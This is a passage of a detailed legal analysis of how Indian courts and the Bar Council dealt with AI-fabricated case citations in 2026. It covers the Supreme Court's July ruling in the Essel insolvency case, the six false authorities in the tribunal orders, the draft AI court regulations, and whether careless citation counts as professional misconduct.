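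The reply also did not specify a penalty. The proceedings an advocate "may face" could end in anything from dismissal of the complaint to removal from the roll, and two State Bar Councils could treat the same carelessness very differently.

No bar council appears to have disciplined an advocate under the existing law in any of the incidents known by then. A guideline on verification would not change that by itself, because someone would still have to start a disciplinary case. Dhankar argued for compulsory checks before filing because discipline comes only after a false citation has wasted the court's time and the other side's money.

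The Supreme Court evidently wanted more than the existing provisions. Four weeks after the press reported the reply, the court formally directed the council to form a committee (IANS, 2026, *SC Zero Tolerance for AI-Generated Fake Judgments*). It gave that direction in the insolvency case, *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, rather than in the property case.

### The case since May

The bench listed *Gummadi Usha Rani* for 26 May 2026, but it is unclear whether that hearing took place. No account of it appears to be public, so the last hearing the press covered is the one on 5 May. No expert panel's report appears to have reached the Court in this case by December 2026.

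The July ruling has undercut the High Court's reasoning. The Supreme Court called a decision based on fake precedents "no decision in the eyes of law", according to IANS. RawLaw's *Supreme Court sets aside NCLT and NCLAT orders* explains that such a decision must be set aside even if the false authority was not the only basis for the result, and that an "iota" of fake material in the reasoning is enough. Justice Tilhari had asked whether the trial judge got the law right. Under the July test, getting the law right no longer saves an order that relies on fake judgments, and the trial judge's order relied on four.

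The defendants therefore have a strong argument for setting aside the August 2025 order. If they succeed, the suit would continue and the commissioner's report could still stand, because a trial judge would have to reconsider their objections and could reject them for the same reasons, citing genuine authorities. Unless the Supreme Court has since changed its interim order, the trial court still cannot act on the report.

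## The draft court regulations and the dispute over disclosing AI use

Justice P.S. Narasimha, one of the two judges hearing the Vijayawada property case, also heads the Supreme Court's AI Committee, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court*. The Supreme Court of India (2026) published the committee's draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026, on 3 June and invited comments until 20 June. On 16 June it extended the deadline to 15 July. The July ruling, which mentioned that regulations were under deliberation, came during the consultation.

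The Court does not appear to have revised the draft or brought it into force by December 2026. An article in the Hindi newspaper Jagran still called the rules a draft in late November. For now, the regulations do not oblige advocates to tell courts that they used AI.

### Where the regulations would apply

Regulation 2 covers the Supreme Court, the High Courts and all other courts, along with tribunals and statutory commissions that decide cases, including the NCLT, the NCLAT and the Income Tax Appellate Tribunal. It probably doesn't cover the tax and customs officers who relied on non-existent decisions, because they work for government departments.

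The rules would start on different dates in different courts. Regulation 1(2) lets the Chief Justice of India choose the date for the Supreme Court, and the Chief Justice of each High Court choose it for that court and the courts and tribunals in its jurisdiction. Different provisions can also start on different dates. An advocate might therefore have to disclose AI use in Delhi but not in Mumbai, possibly for years. National Law University, Jodhpur's *Recommendation on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts* (2026) proposed giving every High Court at most 24 months after the Supreme Court's notification.

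It is also somewhat unclear whether the draft regulations cover advocates. Regulation 2 applies them to the use of AI in a court's "judicial, adjudicatory or administrative function", and an advocate who asks a chatbot for precedents in a private office is not obviously performing such a function. But the definition of "Court process" includes legal research and drafting, and regulation 43 directly addresses parties and their lawyers. A court would probably read the draft as covering advocates, though the Jodhpur university wanted regulation 2 to include them expressly.

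### What an advocate would have to do

Regulation 43(3) contains the main duty. A party or lawyer who uses an AI tool to prepare or submit a pleading, evidence or any other document must disclose the document's "AI-assisted character" to the court. They must file a signed declaration or certificate with the document, using the form in Annexure I.

The committee did not publish Annexure I, so nobody outside it can tell whether the form is a single line or a detailed account of which tool produced which paragraph, or whether it asks the advocate to confirm that the citations are genuine. In *Comments and Suggestions on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a submission from Jawaharlal Nehru University, Mishra, Narain and colleagues asked the committee to publish the missing annexures and hold another round of comments on them.

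The disclosure duty is very broad. The draft excludes general-purpose software from its definition of AI unless the software is "embedded with, augmented by, or functionally dependent upon" AI. Most word processors now meet that description. Supreme Court Observer called it unclear whether an advocate would have to declare grammar suggestions, predictive text or translation software. On a literal reading, an advocate probably would, so the duty would cover minor corrections as well as precedents supplied by a chatbot.

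For any AI-assisted filing, Regulation 43(4) also lets the court ask which system the advocate used, how much it contributed and what steps the advocate took to check the output. Regulation 43(5) adds a separate duty to disclose "synthetic data", in a form still to be settled.

The definitions contain a stricter rule, which few advocates would look for there. Regulation 3(1)(y) defines generative AI and forbids anyone to file its output unless they disclose its origin and it has undergone "verification through a designated centralised mechanism". Regulation 44 creates an AI Content Verification Authority to oversee the standards and tools for this. Read literally, the rule would require every petition containing a paragraph from ChatGPT to pass through an official checking system before filing. The draft leaves the details to the body in charge of AI at each court and does not specify how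 long a check would take or what it would look for. Mishra and colleagues recommended moving the prohibition from the definitions to the main text.

The draft does not explicitly require advocates to look up each judgment before citing it. Regulation 43 does not contain the duty of reasonable diligence in verifying AI material that Supreme Court Observer describes. The nearest equivalent is regulation 8(3), which requires "reasonable care" to verify AI output used in any court. That regulation is about the accountability of officers, and its exceptions concern the officer responsible for the tool, so it seems to be meant for judges and court staff. The Bar Council of India's reply to Parliament, reported the day after the draft came out, was much clearer on this point.

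### What happens if the filing is false

Regulation 43(6) covers documents that are "fabricated, false, misleading, or inaccurate" because AI generated them. Anyone who submits one must "bear full responsibility" and cannot "rely upon the character of the AI output as a defence". The wording is broad enough to cover a fabricated citation, an invented passage, and a real judgment cited for something it does not hold.

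The draft regulations also create a problem of proof that the general law avoids. The court must find that the document is false "by reason of its AI-generated character", and in most of the Indian incidents up to February 2026 nobody publicly admitted using AI. The advocate who told the Supreme Court that his judgments came from websites could argue that regulation 43(6) did not apply to him. A bar council would not need to establish where the false case came from.

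The draft sets no penalty but lets the court make "such orders as it deems fit against the responsible person", which presumably means rejecting the document, ordering costs or making a referral. Courts can already do all of that. They could not use this power to suspend an advocate, because the Supreme Court's 1998 decision leaves suspension to the bar councils. The draft does not mention the Bar Council of India or the State Bar Councils, so it gives judges no guidance on when to involve them.

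It also gives no consequence for an advocate who conceals AI use in a filing that turns out to be accurate. For AI-generated evidence, however, regulation 20(1)(h) absolutely prohibits submitting it as an independent source of evidence without full disclosure, and regulation 21 sends violations to the court's AI Committee, which can order remedial measures. The only measure the regulation names is suspending the AI system, which makes sense for software the court has bought but very little sense for a chatbot on an advocate's phone. Mishra and colleagues noted that there is no provision for action against the individual.

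The draft regulations also give the opposing party little help. Regulation 52 allows someone harmed by a prohibited use of AI to apply to the court for relief, but a fabricated citation is probably not a prohibited use, because it is legal argument rather than evidence. An opponent who spends time searching for a nonexistent judgment would have to ask for costs in the ordinary way.

### What the courts would owe in return

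Regulation 43(1) and (2) would require courts to tell the parties when an AI tool materially assists with a permitted use, such as legal research or finding precedents, that may affect their proceedings. Such notice might have prompted the defendants in Vijayawada to check the trial judge's authorities sooner. Regulation 8(1) would also bar judges from blaming a hallucination for a palpably wrong decision.

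The draft regulations let a responsible officer skip verification by recording reasons in writing, but give advocates no similar exemption. The Jodhpur university wanted the officers' exemption deleted. Regulation 19 also permits courts to use approved tools for "citation verification", so a registry could in principle check an advocate's authorities when the petition arrives. This might do more to stop fabricated citations than any declaration, if the tool searches a reliable database and a person reviews what it flags.

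An Apex Body would set minimum standards for AI in all courts. Under Regulation 22, it would include at least one advocate, chosen by the Chief Justice of India. The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association, which represents the advocates who file cases in the Supreme Court, considered this too little and asked for a seat for its president or a nominee.

### Court rules and conduct rules

A court's procedural rules determine what filings in its cases must contain, and its registry can refuse a filing that does not comply. The Bar Council of India's conduct rules apply to advocates in every forum, and a breach can lead to disciplinary proceedings and the loss of the right to practise. Regulation 43(3) would bind litigants who represent themselves, but the conduct rules do not.

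The two kinds of rule also rest on different powers. Mishra and colleagues explain that Article 145 of the Constitution lets the Supreme Court regulate its own procedure, with the President's approval and subject to Acts of Parliament. High Courts have separate powers over their own procedure and the courts below them, and tribunals take their procedure from the statutes that created them. The draft does not cite any of these powers. Mishra and colleagues saw no evident basis for a body within the Supreme Court to set binding standards for every court. They recommended rules under Article 145 for the Supreme Court and a model text for the others to adopt. Courts have used model rules before, for live-streaming hearings. If the committee does not address this point, advocates penalised under the regulations will have an obvious ground to challenge them.

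Section 34 of the Advocates Act allows a High Court to set conditions for practising there and in its subordinate courts, and section 52 preserves the Supreme Court's power to decide who may plead before it. But the bar councils would still have to decide whether a breach of the AI regulations was professional misconduct.

Advocates could comply with both the regulations and a Bar Council rule despite most differences between them. For example, they could verify citations as the council required and disclose AI use as a court required. The two would conflict if, for instance, a confidentiality rule barred an advocate from revealing how a filing was prepared and a judge demanded that information under regulation 43(4).

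Under regulation 54(2), any other law on the subject prevails over the regulations if the two are inconsistent. The Advocates Act would clearly prevail. A conduct rule made under section 49(1)(c) of that Act with the Chief Justice of India's approval probably would too, since it has statutory force. A Bar Council circular or guideline without that approval is much weaker, and regulation 54(4) ranks the regulations above administrative directions wherever the regulations protect a person better.

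The Jodhpur university's proposed rewording would make the regulations prevail over "administrative circulars, rules, directions, instructions or notifications". The university said it was concerned about arbitrary action by the executive, but "rules" could also cover the Bar Council's rules. In practice, the Chief Justice could prevent most conflicts by virtue of both approving the conduct rules and deciding when the regulations start in the Supreme Court.

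### Should advocates have to disclose?

The Advocates-on-Record Association asked the committee to drop regulations 43(3) and 43(4). LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026) reported the Association's comments on 18 July, three days after the consultation closed. According to Bar and Bench's *SCAORA seeks removal of mandatory AI disclosure requirement for lawyers*, the Association called the disclosure requirement "unjustified" because the Advocates Act and the Supreme Court Rules already make advocates personally responsible for the accuracy of every filing. It also said routine disclosure would be impractical and could prejudice litigants or influence the judge.

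The Association is right about responsibility, but advocates were just as responsible in 2025, when false authorities still reached the courts and no bar council appears to have disciplined anyone. Advocates are also held responsible only after the damage is done, while a declaration submitted with the filing gives the judge and the opponent a reason to check the authorities early. The declaration also creates a record for any disciplinary proceedings. If a cited case turns out not to exist, a disciplinary committee will want to know how it got into the petition, and an advocate who has signed a statement about AI use will find it harder to change their story.

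A disclosure of AI use becomes a less useful warning as more filings carry it. If advocates must declare every grammar suggestion, nearly all of them will attach the same sentence to everything, and judges will stop reading it. The Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre, ended its comments on the draft with the line "AI was used in the analysis and preparation of this response." The line is honest, but the committee cannot tell from it which parts to check. A declaration also depends on the advocate's candour. A dishonest advocate will leave the form blank, and a careless one may well disclose AI use and still file a fabricated citation.

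The fear of prejudice has some basis too. In February 2026, the Chief Justice of India objected to lawyers drafting petitions with AI. A litigant whose advocate has used AI carefully might reasonably worry about giving a declaration to a judge who shares that view. The draft does not forbid judges to hold the declaration against the party, but the committee could fix this by adding one sentence. Urgent cases are harder to address. Supreme Court Observer pointed out that lawyers often prepare habeas corpus petitions, which challenge unlawful detention, within hours, and that a registry might treat a missing declaration as a defect. No one should be detained longer because a declaration about spell-checking is missing.

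Several commentators preferred a narrower duty. Takshashila Institution's *Takshashila Policy Advisory* recommended full disclosure and verification where generative AI affects rights, evidence or legal reasoning, and lighter treatment for routine administrative text. According to an article by the law firm S.S. Rana & Co. published by Chambers and Partners, Singapore's courts do not require a declaration in advance, but court users must be ready to identify the AI-generated parts and explain how they checked them if the court asks. Supreme Court Observer reports that England and Wales, Australia and parts of Canada also require lawyers to verify AI material but generally do not make disclosure a procedural requirement.

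The Singapore approach closely resembles regulation 43(4) without regulation 43(3), and it seems the better choice for India. The Association's objections to routine paperwork have little force when a judge asks about a particular filing, usually because something in it looks wrong. The Association's request to remove regulation 43(4) as well is therefore hard to justify.

The Association proposed that, instead of disclosing AI use, advocates certify that they have personally verified every authority they cite. This addresses the danger of false citations more directly, and it would apply whether a false case came from a chatbot, a website or a junior's notes. But the Association suggested adding it only to the certificate that accompanies a special leave petition, a request for the Supreme Court's permission to appeal. These petitions are filed only in the Supreme Court, while most of the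 known false authorities surfaced in trial courts, tribunals and High Courts.

The argument from professional duty also applies only to lawyers. Mohammed Yasin, who had no lawyer in the Bombay High Court, owed no duties under the Advocates Act. Even if the committee accepts everything the Association says about its members, it will still need a rule for people who represent themselves and use chatbots.

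## The July 2026 judgment and the insolvency case behind it

Justices P.S. Narasimha and Alok Aradhe, who were also hearing the Vijayawada property case, issued the eleven-page July ruling. The first nine of its 21 paragraphs discuss AI and the courts in general. The dispute, over an unpaid loan, first appears in paragraph 10.

### The loan and the guarantee

In December 2013, Jammu and Kashmir Bank agreed to lend up to Rs 200 crore (2 billion rupees) to Pan India Utilities Distribution Company. Essel Infraprojects, a company in the same group, mortgaged 196 acres of land at Gorai in Mumbai to secure the loan and signed a corporate guarantee, promising to repay the loan itself if the bank demanded it. Tripathi (2025), in *NCLAT OKs order to admit Jammu & Kashmir Bk IBC plea*, links Essel to the media owner Subhash Chandra.

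The group then reorganised. In April 2014 the Bombay High Court approved a demerger that moved the Gorai project, including the land, to an Essel subsidiary. In June it approved the subsidiary's merger into another company, Pan India Infraprojects. The land had a new owner within six months of the loan, and the main question in the case became whether the guarantee had moved with the land.

In November 2017 the bank renewed the loan at a lower limit. Essel no longer owned the Gorai land, which the bank valued at about Rs 796 crore, so the bank asked Pan India Infraprojects for a new mortgage and a guarantee of its own. According to the bank, Pan India Infraprojects never gave the guarantee. The renewal letter did not mention Essel's guarantee but left the other loan terms unchanged.

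By March 2019 the borrower owed Rs 69.97 crore in principal and had admitted the default, blaming a shortage of cash. The bank demanded payment from Essel on 29 October 2019. Essel did not pay, so the bank applied to the NCLT in Mumbai to put it into insolvency, claiming Rs 87.43 crore with interest and charges.

The NCLT admitted the State Bank of India's application against Essel on 1 March 2023 and dismissed Jammu and Kashmir Bank's as redundant. Pooja Ramesh Singh, an Essel director, appealed, and the NCLAT set the admission aside on 28 April, according to *Essel Infraprojects Limited*, a list of orders on the company from the insolvency regulator, IBBI. Jammu and Kashmir Bank then revived its own application. Singh also brought the later appeals in that case, as a "suspended" director (a company's board loses its powers when insolvency begins).

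Essel did not dispute the debt or the default. It argued that its liability had moved to other companies along with the land, and that it would hardly have given up the property while keeping the duty to repay. It also argued that the 2017 letter had replaced its guarantee, and that the bank was already pursuing both the borrower and Pan India Infraprojects. Its technical objections included the lack of a stated date of default and the bank officer's authority to file the application.

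### The six authorities

The NCLT rejected all of this on 28 August 2024. Reeta Kohli and Madhu Sinha heard the case, and Sinha wrote the order, NCLT's *Jammu and Kashmir Bank Limited V/s Essel Infraprojects Limited* (2024). Its findings cite six supposed Supreme Court decisions, each for a different point, and no other precedent. The Supreme Court checked the six citations and found, in paragraph 15 of its July ruling, that three are fabricated and the other three attach an invented passage to a real judgment. The last column below gives the paragraph numbers in the NCLT's order.

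| Authority cited by the NCLT | What the Supreme Court found | What the NCLT used it to support |
|---|---|---|
| *State Bank of India v. Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure*, 2020 SCC OnLine SC 341 | Wrong citation: the reference belongs to *M. Subramaniam v. S. Janaki*. Invented passage | Essel's guarantee survived a renewal letter that did not mention it (para 44) |
| *Everest Kento Cylinders Ltd. v. Union of India*, (2015) 2 SCC 1 | Correct citation, invented passage | Asking another company for a guarantee did not cancel Essel's (para 45) |
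| *ICICI Bank Ltd. v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate Ltd.*, (2019) 16 SCC 528 | Does not exist | A guarantee survives a corporate restructuring (para 47) |
| *V.S. Dempo & Co. Ltd. v. Reliance Communications Ltd.*, (2021) 10 SCC 176 | Does not exist | A missing date of default does not defeat an insolvency application (para 49) |
| *Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty*, (2018) 16 SCC 228 | Correct citation, invented passage | The bank could pursue Essel as well as the other companies (para 51) |
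| *Sarbjit Singh v. Union Bank of India*, (2022) 7 SCC 464 | Does not exist | A general power of attorney allowed the bank's officer to file the application (para 53) |

The quotations look odd even without checking them against a law report. Five of the six describe the court as an outside observer would, as in "The Court emphasized that a general corporate guarantee remains enforceable". That phrasing is unusual in a judge's own decision but common in chatbot summaries of cases. The passages also fit the dispute suspiciously well. The one credited to *ICICI Bank* concerns a company that transfers assets and liabilities in a restructuring, as Essel had done.

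The two passages are also inconsistent. In the *State Bank* passage, a corporate guarantee is "an independent contract", but one paragraph later, in the words attributed to *Everest Kento*, it is "dependent on the underlying transaction".

The NCLT had a better source in clause 8 of the guarantee, which provides that no absorption or amalgamation of Essel with another company will end the guarantee. Essel had mentioned the clause itself, arguing that the demerger overrode it. Sinha's order quotes other parts of the guarantee but not clause 8, and relies on the non-existent *ICICI Bank* decision for much the same point. Another sign of haste is that the order's closing directions admit "Company Petition No.1037", which is not the number of the bank's application.

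### Where the authorities came from

No advocate in the case seems to have cited any of the six. In its affidavit, the bank attributed them to the tribunal's own research (paragraph 16). The bank had an obvious interest in saying this, but the NCLT's order supports it. Its summary of the bank's arguments contains no case law, and the members introduce the authorities with phrases such as "This Bench relies on the precedent".

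It is still unknown whether one of the two members or someone on the tribunal's staff did the research. Unlike the Vijayawada trial judge, the NCLT's members gave no explanation that the Supreme Court recorded. Singh's senior counsel, Madhavi Divan, called the authorities "probably AI-generated" (paragraph 14), and the judges treated that as established, which was very likely right given how the passages read.

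The NCLAT dismissed Singh's appeal on 11 September 2025 and, as Tripathi reported, found no error in the NCLT's order. Its own reasoning relied on clause 8 and did not depend on any of the false authorities. But in a paragraph that the Supreme Court later quoted, it also repeated all six authorities on the NCLT's list as support for the view that the guarantee survived. The NCLT had cited at least two of them on other points, *V.S. Dempo* on the date of default and *Sarbjit Singh* on the power of attorney. The appellate members had apparently not checked the list against the order under appeal or the law reports. NCLAT's *Supp Causelist IV 11.09.2025* (2025) shows that three members were due to give the judgment, so five members across the two tribunals probably failed to catch the false authorities.

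Singh's lawyers may also have been slow to notice. The Supreme Court's summary of her case before the NCLAT mentions only the restructuring and the 2017 letter. A losing party has good reason to look up the authorities used against it, but these stood for 22 months.

### The Court's reasoning

Singh appealed to the Supreme Court within days. On 22 September 2025, Justice Narasimha, then sitting with Justice Atul S. Chandurkar, issued notice to the bank and ordered the parties to maintain the status quo (Supreme Court of India, *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd & Anr*, 2025).

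The judges begin the July ruling by resolving to adopt AI as an aid to adjudication, while keeping "total and absolute control" with a human involved at every stage (paragraph 1). They accept that AI can improve on human effort, but warn that people may come to depend on it (paragraph 2). Courts absorbed earlier technologies without trouble, they say, but AI is different because it offers "an alternative to our own thinking" (paragraph 3).

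In paragraph 4, which is closer to philosophy than law, the judges argue that nobody is born able to tell truth from falsehood or right from wrong. People acquire the ability through training and experience and keep it through constant practice, which the judges call *saadhana*, a word for disciplined, often spiritual, effort. On this view, a judge who habitually delegates thinking to a machine gradually loses the skill the job requires.

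In paragraph 5, the judges say that court orders and declaratory judgments cannot resolve the wider question of how to control AI, which needs public policy and enforceable regulations. They make several declarations of their own in paragraph 7, but limit them to false precedents and add that the ruling has no bearing on the "rightful use of AI".

In paragraph 6, the judges compare the use of hallucinated material as precedent to a release of methyl isocyanate, the gas that leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal in 1984 and killed thousands of people. They call it "invisible, insidious, and catastrophic by the time anyone notices". "Invisible" is fair for a list that got past two tribunals, but "catastrophic" is harder to accept on these facts. The three fabricated citations were easy to expose, and the harm was delay, extra cost and an unreliable order in a commercial case.

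In paragraph 7, the Court says that courts must show zero tolerance for "producing, citing or using AI-generated precedents without verification", and that an advocate who cites such judgments without verifying them commits misconduct. Whether the statement about misconduct is binding, and how far, is open to argument, partly because no advocate in this case appears to have cited such a judgment without verifying it.

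The Court called it "a serious lapse" for a judge to rely on fake or hallucinated precedents. The same two judges had used a stronger word, "misconduct", in the property case in February, and they did not explain the change.

In paragraph 7, the judges also state the rule that even "an iota" of fake material makes a ruling "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether the material influenced the ruling directly or indirectly. They base this rule on the integrity of adjudication. Singh therefore did not have to show that the NCLT would have decided differently with genuine authorities, and the NCLAT's reliance on clause 8 could not save its judgment.

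### The direction and the orders

In paragraph 8, the judges say that declaring a prohibition is not enough and that "consequential action" must follow. In paragraph 9, they apply this to advocates who present fake and hallucinated material to a court as precedent. They direct the Bar Council of India, as "the apex statutory body", to "constitute a committee and deliberate on this issue". The council must take this up "with utmost seriousness", "prescribe a guiding principle to prevent such occurrences", and lay down "the disciplinary action that will follow a violation of the norms".

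The judges did not give the council a deadline. Unlike their oral request in May, this is a formal order, but it does not require outside members or a report to the Court.

No paragraph does the same for judges. Paragraph 9 begins "So far as the responsibility of the bar is concerned", which suggests that a paragraph on judges will follow, but paragraph 10 turns to the loan.

In paragraph 17 the judges call a decision based on hallucinated material a "subversion of the rule of law". In paragraph 18 they set aside both tribunals' orders and restore the bank's application for the NCLT to decide afresh, expressing no opinion on its merits. Because the application was already old, in paragraph 20 they tell the NCLT to decide it "preferably within a period of two weeks", which meant by 16 July, and require the parties to maintain the status quo until then.

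### The second NCLT order

The NCLT took 53 days to decide. On 24 August 2026, two different members, Vinay Goel and Charanjeet Singh Gulati, again admitted Essel into insolvency in *Jammu And Kashmir Bank Limited Vs Essel Infraprojects Limited* (2026). They appointed the same interim resolution professional, Hemant J. Mehta.

Goel and Gulati reached that result differently, by reducing the dispute to whether Essel was still liable under the guarantee and relying mainly on the guarantee's text. Clause 8 keeps the guarantee in force if Essel merges with another company. Clause 9 makes it additional to any other security the bank holds, so the bank could ask Pan India Infraprojects for more security without releasing Essel. Clause 11 binds Essel until the loan is repaid. The demerger scheme moved the liabilities of the Gorai project, but the members found nothing in it that transferred the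 guarantee.

The members also rejected the technical objections without relying on invented authorities. The guarantee was payable on demand, so the bank could treat 29 October 2019, the date of its demand, as the date of default. Two clauses of the power of attorney allowed the bank's officer to start recovery proceedings. The members called the rule allowing a creditor to pursue several companies over one debt "well settled" without citing a case. A citation would have been better, but its absence did not misrepresent any Supreme Court decision.

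Essel relied on two provisions of the Indian Contract Act. Under section 62, parties can replace an old contract with a new one. Under section 133, a change to the loan terms without the guarantor's consent frees the guarantor from liability for later transactions. Essel argued that the 2017 letter had done both, and cited three Supreme Court decisions, one of them from 2026. Goel and Gulati discussed each decision and explained why it did not help Essel. They reasoned that the letter had not changed the borrower's duty to repay, and that the old guarantee could stand alongside the new security.

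Essel also accused the bank of changing its position. It said the bank had argued in the liquidation of Pan India Infraprojects that this company had replaced Essel under both the mortgage and the guarantee. The members replied that a bank may have more than one guarantor. The NCLT's ruling in that liquidation gives their conclusion some support. It held that the mortgage still bound Pan India Infraprojects, but that Essel's guarantee did not automatically do so, according to Free Press Journal's *NCLT Allows J&K Bank's Appeal, Recognises It As Secured Creditor*.

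None of the six authorities reappears in the August order. The order miscites *Himachal Pradesh Financial Corporation v. Pawna Corporation*, a decision the bank relied on, as "(2015) 5 SCC 6/7", probably a slip for page 617. Someone who searched only by that reference might wrongly suspect another fabricated citation.

Goel and Gulati record that the Supreme Court set aside the first order, but they do not explain why, mention AI, or describe how they checked the authorities they cite. Insolvency Tracker's *NCLT go-ahead to insolvency process against Subhash Chandra firm Essel Infraprojects* covers the decision only as a dispute over a guarantee.

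The bank was therefore back at the start of the insolvency process almost exactly two years after the first admission. The false authorities caused only part of that delay, since Singh appealed to the NCLAT on other grounds and might well have gone on to the Supreme Court anyway. No appeal against the August order appears to be public.

### Consequences at the tribunals

Nobody at the NCLT or the NCLAT appears to have faced any consequences by December 2026. The Supreme Court did not name the members in its judgment, order an inquiry or refer the matter to anyone with power over them. Justice Devdas had gone further in the case of the Bengaluru civil judge. The August order does not explain why the members were changed for the rehearing, and the change may have been routine.

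The NCLT does not seem to have given its members new instructions on research either. The circulars it listed between the July ruling and 8 September 2026 deal with matters such as double-sided printing, certified copies and daily case lists.

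## What the misconduct ruling and the direction legally require

The Supreme Court could have decided the insolvency appeal in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026) without mentioning advocates. No advocate appears to have cited the six false authorities, and the judges set aside both orders because the tribunals had relied on those authorities. The sentence on misconduct in paragraph 7 therefore did not affect the outcome for the bank or Essel.

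The reasoning that a court's decision depends on is its *ratio decidendi*, and any other remarks are *obiter dicta*. The sentence on misconduct is almost certainly obiter. The rule that courts must set aside a decision based on fake precedents is ratio, at least in part. The direction to the Bar Council of India is an order, so the council must obey it whether the surrounding reasoning is ratio or obiter.

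### How far the Supreme Court's remarks bind

Article 141 of the Constitution makes law declared by the Supreme Court "binding on all courts within the territory of India". In *Director of Settlements v. M.R. Apparao* (2002), the Court said that an obiter remark may not bind as precedent but still carries considerable weight, according to an extract published by Tax Management India. Another passage of the judgment, reproduced by Law Web (2021), extends the binding law to observations on "points raised and decided" in a case. As far as the July judgment shows, neither side raised the question of advocates' misconduct.

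Lower courts rarely ignore such remarks. In 1975 the Bombay High Court considered even the Supreme Court's obiter "entitled to the highest respect". Law and Other Things' *Between NBCC and Silpi* cites a decision that requires lower courts to follow obiter unless the Supreme Court has directly decided the same point the other way. But obiter does not bind later benches of the Supreme Court, as nine judges held in the *Property Owners Association* case in November 2024, according to Legal Service India.

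Justice Narasimha, who sat on the July bench, had already taken a strict view of what counts as precedent. *SC: Clarity of Judgment Must to Avoid Dilemma* (Anand, 2025) reports that he and Justice Pankaj Mithal suggested in *NBCC* in January 2025 that judges should state whether a ruling settles one dispute or lays down binding law. They declined to treat an earlier bench's statement about the registration of small businesses as binding, because the question had not been properly before that bench. According to Law and Other Things, a binding statement must be express, reasoned and based on conscious consideration of the issue.

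The sentence on misconduct is express. In paragraph 6, the Court says it needs to "clarify the position of law", which shows that the judges meant to lay down a rule. But they give little reasoning for it. They do not discuss the Advocates Act or any earlier decision on careless advocates, and they do not record hearing the Bar Council. A later bench could depart from the sentence under the standard that Justice Narasimha himself helped to set.

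A disciplinary committee has less room to dismiss the July statement as a passing remark. Article 141 refers to courts, and a committee of advocates is not obviously a court. But Article 144 directs all authorities to act in support of the Supreme Court's decisions, as *Supreme Court: Obedience To Binding Precedent Is A Constitutional Duty* explains. The last appeal in any disciplinary case also goes to the Supreme Court, so a committee that dismissed the statement would risk reversal.

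### Is carelessness enough?

The older cases are more lenient toward careless advocates than paragraph 7 appears to be. The leading one is *In the Matter of P. an Advocate* (1963), usually called *In re 'P'*. P. had won costs for his client in the Supreme Court and had six weeks to file the bill of costs. He took Rs 60 from the client to file it, filed it about ten months late, and did nothing when the registry returned it. A year later he asked for another Rs 200 and got it. The client, who wrote to him repeatedly, stood to lose more than Rs 2,000.

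Five judges held that "mere negligence or error of judgment" is not professional misconduct, but that gross negligence can be. They accepted that a court may ask whether the negligence involved "moral turpitude or delinquency", and told courts to read that phrase broadly, to cover anything dishonest, immoral or unethical. They disbelieved P.'s excuses and removed him from the roll for five years, but they did not make an intention to deceive part of the test.

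Later benches have mostly used the distinction to clear advocates. According to Indian Kanoon's summary of *P.D. Khandekar* (1984), the Court held that negligence without moral delinquency is not misconduct, and that a committee must not infer misconduct from suspicion alone. The Supreme Court of India (1988) faulted a disciplinary committee for not asking whether the advocate had a dishonest motive and whether any negligence was culpable.

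The most useful case for an advocate caught with a false citation is probably *Kumaravelu*. V.P. Kumaravelu was the government's lawyer in the civil courts of Madras, and the state lost two suits because nobody defended them. In one, the court agreed to reopen the suit if the government paid Rs 20 in costs, but nobody paid. His staff had not given him the papers. The Bar Council of India reprimanded him for "constructive negligence".

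In *V.P. Kumaravelu v. The Bar Council of India* (1997), Justice Sujata Manohar agreed that Kumaravelu was negligent and could not blame only his staff, but set aside the finding of misconduct because he had shown no moral turpitude or delinquency. The judgment is sometimes read too broadly. Under it, negligence without moral fault "may not" be misconduct, depending on the facts of each case, and gross negligence or dereliction of duty still qualifies.

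A committee also has to explain why it considers negligence gross. In *T.A. Kathiru Kunju v. Jacob Mathai*, Justice Dipak Misra (2017) reversed a reprimand of an advocate who had failed to get a receipt for a client's cheque. The Bar Council of India had called this gross negligence without analysing the point. The judgment also restates the standard of proof, a "convincing preponderance of evidence", which is higher than in a civil suit and lower than in a criminal trial.

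Paragraph 7 mentions neither gross negligence nor intent. Read alone, it treats every unverified citation of an AI-generated judgment as misconduct. But a two-judge bench cannot overrule the five-judge bench in *In re 'P'*, which directly decided the question of negligence, so *In re 'P'* should prevail wherever it conflicts with paragraph 7.

They need not conflict very often. Citing a judgment that nobody has looked up can reasonably count as gross negligence in itself, because the check takes minutes, the advocate is asking a judge to rely on the citation, and courts have been giving warnings since 2023. On this reading, failure to verify is enough, even without intent to deceive. That was probably true before July, but the ruling makes it much harder for an advocate to argue that the lapse was minor.

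The judges seem to have understood the difference between carelessness and deceit. In a footnote, they describe how a junior lawyer at the English firm Pinsent Masons accepted a statutory quotation that an AI program had invented, and the supervising partners missed it. The English judge publicly rebuked the firm but did not begin contempt proceedings, because there was no deliberate dishonesty. The firm then reported itself to its regulator.

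A disciplinary committee can still clear an advocate on the facts, for example if it finds that the advocate checked the citation and a commercial database was wrong, or that the evidence does not show who submitted it. It can also reprimand an advocate instead of suspending them. Five days after the July ruling, in *Ajay Vijh v. Indian Banks Association* (2026), the same two judges held that questions about an advocate's conduct, competence or negligence fall within the "exclusive domain" of the disciplinary bodies. A bank had put Vijh on an industry list of people involved in fraud because he had missed an earlier sale of some land when advising on its ownership. The judges ordered his name removed and said the bank should have taken any complaint to the State Bar Council.

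### Four filings

The simplest case, which paragraph 7 covers exactly, is an advocate who copies a fabricated citation from a chatbot into a petition and files it unchecked. The misconduct should be easy to prove, because an honest search would have exposed the citation, so its presence in the petition is strong evidence that nobody searched. An advocate who took the false case from a website could argue that the ruling covers only "AI-generated precedents", but would still have to explain under *In re 'P'* why nobody looked the case up.

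The ruling also covers an invented passage attributed to a real judgment, though the wording fits less neatly because it is odd to call a judgment that exists AI-generated. Paragraph 7 ends by applying the ruling to "fake or hallucinated material" presented as precedent, and three of the six authorities in the insolvency case were real judgments with invented passages attributed to them. Free Press Journal's *Supreme Court Sounds Alarm On Overdependence On AI* also interprets the direction to the Bar Council as covering passages wrongly attributed to genuine orders.

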